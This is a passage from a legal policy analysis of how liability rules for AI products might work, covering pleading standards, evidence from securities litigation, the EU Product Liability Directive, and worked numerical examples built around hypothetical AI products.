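Knowledge matters mainly in the claim over warnings. The plaintiff would have to prove that, when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it in light of the science of the time. A strong-inference rule would have little effect on this claim, because the plaintiff could prove that the developer should have foreseen the risk instead of proving that it knew. The timing could cause more trouble, because the bill does not explain when a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers leaves the developer's control. A tyre leaves its maker's control when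 the company ships it, but such a chatbot may stay on those computers for as long as anyone uses it. If it never leaves the developer's control, a court might count what the developer learned up to the injury.

Unlike the Y2K Act, the bill's evidence rule would ease the plaintiff's burden. In a case over careless design, a court could infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. The Dosewell family might not have to identify the fault with doses entered in micrograms. They could argue that a working dose checker does not ordinarily let through a tenfold overdose. The developer would reply that even a good AI system makes occasional mistakes, so one miss does not show a defect. The family would have a stronger case if the overdose was obvious and the hospital had entered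 the order correctly.

A similar state bill in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (SB 3502), would cover defective design, inadequate instructions or warnings, and broken express warranties. As in the Senate bill, a business that uses an AI system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would make state of mind much more important. It would protect developers of frontier models from liability for certain very large disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. Victims who could otherwise rely on negligence would have to argue about what the developer knew and ignored.

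The effect would depend heavily on who had to prove recklessness. *Jones v. Bock* treated a prisoner's failure to use the prison's grievance system as a defence that officials had to raise, so the prisoner did not have to address it in the complaint. If a court treated the Illinois protection in the same way, victims could sue over the disaster without pleading recklessness, and the developer would have to show that it had not been reckless. If recklessness were part of the victims' claim, they would have to plead it from the start. In federal court they would need to allege facts that made it plausible, and in an Illinois court they would have to meet the state's pleading rules, which the legislature could make stricter.

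## Would such a rule stop weak claims or sound ones?

If a legislature required people injured by AI to plead a strong inference that the developer knew of the danger, it would presumably hope to stop baseless suits and let good ones through. Congress had the same aim when it adopted the strong-inference requirement for securities cases in 1995, and researchers have since tried to measure whether it succeeded.

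### Securities suits before and after 1995

Suits that are never filed leave no record, so Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009), in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, estimated which earlier suits investors' lawyers would not have brought under the Act. They collected 98 class actions from 1991 to 1995 and 121 from 1996 to 2000, about half of them against computer companies. They matched each sued company with one in the same industry that had not been sued by its investors, though its share price had fallen by a similar amount in a day.

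They used the later cases to build a statistical model of the factors that led investors to sue, such as the company's size, the fall in its share price and whether it had corrected its accounts. They then applied the model to the companies from before the Act. If the model gave low odds of a suit to companies that investors had in fact sued, the Act had probably discouraged suits of that kind.

The researchers used the outcomes of the early suits to separate weak ones from sound ones. They classed a suit as a nuisance if the company won or if it settled for less than 0.5 percent of its market value.

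| Early suits and their matched companies | Number of companies | Share actually sued | Share the model predicts under the Act | Chance of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance suits | 80 | 50% | 41% | 27% |
| Suits with larger settlements | 112 | 51% | 36% | 3% |
| Larger settlements, no hard evidence before the suit | 104 | 48% | 33% | 3% |

The shares start near half only because the researchers paired each sued company with one that investors had not sued. The Act seems to have discouraged suits that used to earn substantial settlements, without clear evidence that it discouraged nuisance suits. But the two falls, of 15 and 9 percentage points, are too close in samples this small to prove that the Act discouraged sound suits more than nuisance suits.

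"Hard evidence" in the last row means that the company had announced a correction to its accounts or the Securities and Exchange Commission had announced an investigation. Only eight companies in the group with larger settlements had such evidence, too few to show whether it protected a suit. AI developers do not formally restate safety test results the way companies restate earnings, so many claims about AI safety would probably resemble the suits without hard evidence.

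Two of the same researchers had earlier judged the Act more favourably. Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, found that accounting problems were correlated with the outcomes of suits after the Act but not before it, and concluded that the Act had helped to discourage frivolous suits. Both findings can be true, because a rule that stops every suit without an accounting scandal leaves only suits with one, whether the suits it stopped were frivolous or sound.

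Neither study measures the effect of *Tellabs*, which came later. Choi and colleagues mention one comparison of stricter and looser tests. In it, Adam Pritchard and Hillary Sale found that judges in the Ninth Circuit, whose test was then among the strictest, were significantly more likely to dismiss complaints than judges in the Second Circuit. The two circuits may also have received different kinds of complaint, which could explain some of the difference.

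### What dismissal rates leave out

More recent figures show how often defendants win, but not whether they should have. NERA, an economic consultancy, studied securities class actions filed and resolved between 2016 and 2025. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that defendants filed motions to dismiss in 96 percent of them. The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026) reports that judges ruled on 73 percent of those motions and granted 62 percent of the ones they decided, nearly always for good. In the first half of 2026, 105 suits ended, 65 by dismissal and 40 by settlement, according to NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026).

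Drug and medical-device companies, whose cases often concern safety, do about as well as other defendants. In 2025, they won 59 percent of the motions that could have ended a case, according to Sidley's *Securities Litigation Against Life Sciences Companies*.

The figures for AI are harder to interpret because they cover so few suits. The 2025 edition of Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* reports that by the end of 2025, judges or investors had dismissed 38 percent of the AI-related suits filed in 2021, compared with 56 percent of other suits. Among suits filed in 2023, the AI suits had the higher dismissal rate, at 57 percent compared with 46 percent. But investors filed only eight AI suits in 2021 and seven in 2023, so the AI percentages represent three dismissals and four, respectively. A better comparison may be possible in a few years, since the 2026 midyear edition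 counts 15 new AI suits in the first half of the year.

None of these figures can show how many dismissed claims were true. When a judge dismisses a suit before discovery, the company doesn't have to hand over its files, and nobody learns what its executives knew. A dismissal rate of 62 percent is consistent with every dismissed claim being false, or with half of them being true. Settlements are an imperfect guide too, because a company may pay to end a claim it would probably have defeated.

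### A hundred invented claims

An example in which the truth is known shows what the real figures hide. Suppose lawyers are considering 100 claims that an AI developer knew of a defect that hurt someone, and the developer really did know in 30 of them. In 40 percent of the true cases, outsiders can find a telling document, such as a copy of the hospital's letter about Dosewell. In 10 percent of the false cases they find something that looks equally strong, such as an email that the executive never read. A strong-inference rule lets through only the claims with such a document:

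30 true claims × 40% = 12 go forward, and the rule stops 18

70 false claims × 10% = 7 go forward, and the rule stops 63

The rule would look successful to judges because the share of true claims would rise from 30 percent of those filed to 63 percent of those that survived (12 of 19). They would not see that they had also dismissed 18 of the 30 claims against developers who knew of the danger.

The number of true claims the rule stops depends heavily on the 40 percent figure. If only that figure changes, the rule still stops 63 false claims and lets seven through.

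| True cases in which outsiders find a document | True claims that go forward | True claims stopped | Share of surviving claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 30% |
| 20% | 6 | 24 | 46% |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 63% |
| 60% | 18 | 12 | 72% |
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 77% |

In the first row, the rule stops 90 claims, and the 10 that survive are no more likely to be true than the ones it stopped.

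Whether the 40 percent rule is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose stopping a false claim saves $2 million in legal costs. Stopping 63 saves $126 million, so the rule breaks even if each of the 18 lost true claims costs victims and the public $7 million. With 80 percent access to documents, only six true claims are lost, and the break-even figure rises to $21 million. (This ignores the cost of litigating the true claims.)

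Access to evidence would also vary with the kind of defect. Families and doctors who report psychosis among Larkspur users can keep copies of their reports, but the developer may never share a red-team report outside the company. The rule would therefore tend to allow claims about dangers that outsiders had reported and block claims about dangers that the developer had found itself and kept secret.

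### What the rule might save

Supporters of the rule can point first to the cost of discovery, since an AI developer might have to search years of test records and millions of conversations. But judges can already limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, and the rule might save less in injury suits than in securities suits. The Dosewell family, for example, could plead negligence, which would usually let them see the developer's files without proving what it knew, and then ask for punitive damages based on what they found. Congress could prevent this by halting discovery for the whole case, but that would also delay the negligence claim.

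The second argument is that a company might pay to settle a claim it expects to win. Choi and colleagues list reasons for this, including legal fees, bad publicity and the risk of bankrupting damages. Suppose a family has a 5 percent chance of winning $10 million, and the developer would spend $3 million defending itself. The claim is worth only $500,000, but fighting it would cost the developer $3.5 million on average, so the developer would do better to settle for $3 million.

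But the family's lawyer has costs too. If a trial would cost her $1 million, she would lose money on average by going ahead, so the developer could refuse to settle and expect her to drop the case. The pressure to settle is greater when the same lawyers represent thousands of people and can spread the cost among them. This is normal in securities class actions and could happen if many Larkspur users sued together.

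The third argument is that safety staff will write more frankly if they don't expect a hostile lawyer to read their work. A strong-inference rule would keep more files from plaintiffs, so it might encourage frankness. Opponents could answer that it would give developers a new reason to write nothing, because a suit could not begin without a document.

Suppose a developer knew of a defect. The numbers here are invented. A jury that saw a candid memo about the defect would find knowledge 90 percent of the time. Without a memo, lawyers could still question engineers under oath, and the jury would find knowledge 50 percent of the time. If every victim gets discovery, the memo raises the developer's risk of that finding by 40 percentage points. If victims need a document to get discovery, and outsiders find the memo in 40 percent of cases, the risk is 36 percent with the memo and close to zero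 without it. The memo then adds about 36 points, so the developer is about equally tempted not to write it under either rule.

If outsiders could find the memo in 80 percent of cases, perhaps because former employees were free to speak, the memo would add 72 points under the strong-inference rule. Better access would make the rule more accurate, but it would also give a cynical developer more reason to avoid putting its concerns in writing.

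Few developers would stop keeping records altogether. Engineers need them to fix faults, a developer that tested too little could be liable for negligence, and laws such as California's SB 53 require some documentation. More likely, people would write "call me" instead of describing the problem. That change would be hard to study because memos that are never written, like suits that are never filed, leave no record.

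### The European approach

European lawmakers have chosen to give injured people earlier access to the developer's files. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer knew of the defect.

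Even that has been difficult, because manufacturers know far more about their products than the people those products injure, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* points out. If the child's family lived in Lyon, they would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, such as the drug order and a record showing that Dosewell gave no warning. This is more than Rule 8 requires of an American complaint. If the family then asked, the French court would have to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests on doses entered in micrograms. The order could cover only what was necessary and proportionate, and the court could protect trade secrets.

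The court would presume that Dosewell was defective if the developer failed to disclose the evidence, or if the family showed that the software had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or that an obvious malfunction had caused the injury. If claimants still face excessive difficulty proving their case after disclosure, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court would presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once they show that it is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps by proving that the hospital had switched the warnings off.

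The law firm CMS warns that the threat of a presumption may tempt manufacturers to hand over huge quantities of material, and expects that they will also have to prepare summaries that help the other side. The concern about volume is reasonable, since a family could be overwhelmed by a million test logs. The concern about summaries is somewhat overstated, because the directive lets a court require an understandable presentation only if the cost and effort are proportionate.

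When a product is meant to prevent damage, as Dosewell is, the directive requires courts to take into account any failure to do so. An article in The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, criticizes an American doctrine with a similar effect. It argues that every accident a safety measure was meant to prevent will look like a malfunction, however careful the design, and calls the result a "perfection tax". A company that sells no dose checker avoids this burden, even if nurses miss more overdoses without one. The European rule is milder because the failure is only one of several circumstances courts consider, and the test is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect.

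The directive would not help an investor or a company such as Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover harm from a model still in testing. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over such harm.

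A separate AI liability directive might have filled some of these gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

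### Presuming that the AI malfunctioned

American judges could adopt a presumption of their own. In *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, Hiller and Sewell (2025) propose that courts presume a malfunction when an advanced and opaque AI system makes consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or seller could rebut it by explaining how the system reached its decision. Hiller and Sewell argue that this puts the duty to explain on whoever is best able to explain, and they apply the idea to a suit over AI in hiring.

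The proposal suits a rejected job applicant, who can see the decision but not the reasons for it. It is less convincing as a general rule about accidents, because an opaque system may work well, and a developer that cannot explain an answer would lose even if the answer was right.

The presumption also concerns how the system behaved, so it would not prove what the developer knew. Courts should hesitate to extend it to the developer's knowledge, because if even the developer cannot explain an opaque system, there is reason to doubt that it knew about a particular defect.

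### Reading a few documents first

A judge could instead order limited discovery before deciding whether a claim about knowledge should continue. In the Dosewell case, she might ask for the launch-review minutes, the test results for the version the hospital used, and any earlier reports of the same fault.

Suppose an ordinary plausibility test is applied to the same 100 invented claims and lets through all 30 true ones and 40 of the 70 false ones. The judge orders this limited disclosure in all 70 cases that pass. If the records support the claim in 80 percent of the true cases and 10 percent of the false ones, 24 true claims and four false ones continue. The strong-inference rule let through 12 true claims and seven false ones, assuming outsiders found a document in 40 percent of true cases.

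The extra accuracy costs money. If limited disclosure costs $100,000 a case and full discovery $2 million, the total is $63 million:

70 × $100,000 + 28 × $2 million = $63 million

Under the strong-inference rule, full discovery in 19 cases would cost $38 million. Full discovery in all 70 plausible cases would cost $140 million. The middle course would cost $25 million more than the strong-inference rule and save 12 more true claims from dismissal, or about $2.1 million per additional claim.

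These figures depend on the judge asking for the right records and the developer keeping them. A developer whose managers discuss defects only by telephone would have few records to hand over. The judge could partly make up for that by letting the family's lawyer question one person, such as the head of safety, under oath for a few hours.

Federal judges can already do much of this in injury suits. The Supreme Court noted in *Crawford-El* that trial judges may keep discovery narrow and decide its order. In securities suits, the discovery stay generally prevents this, so Congress would have to change the statute to allow it.
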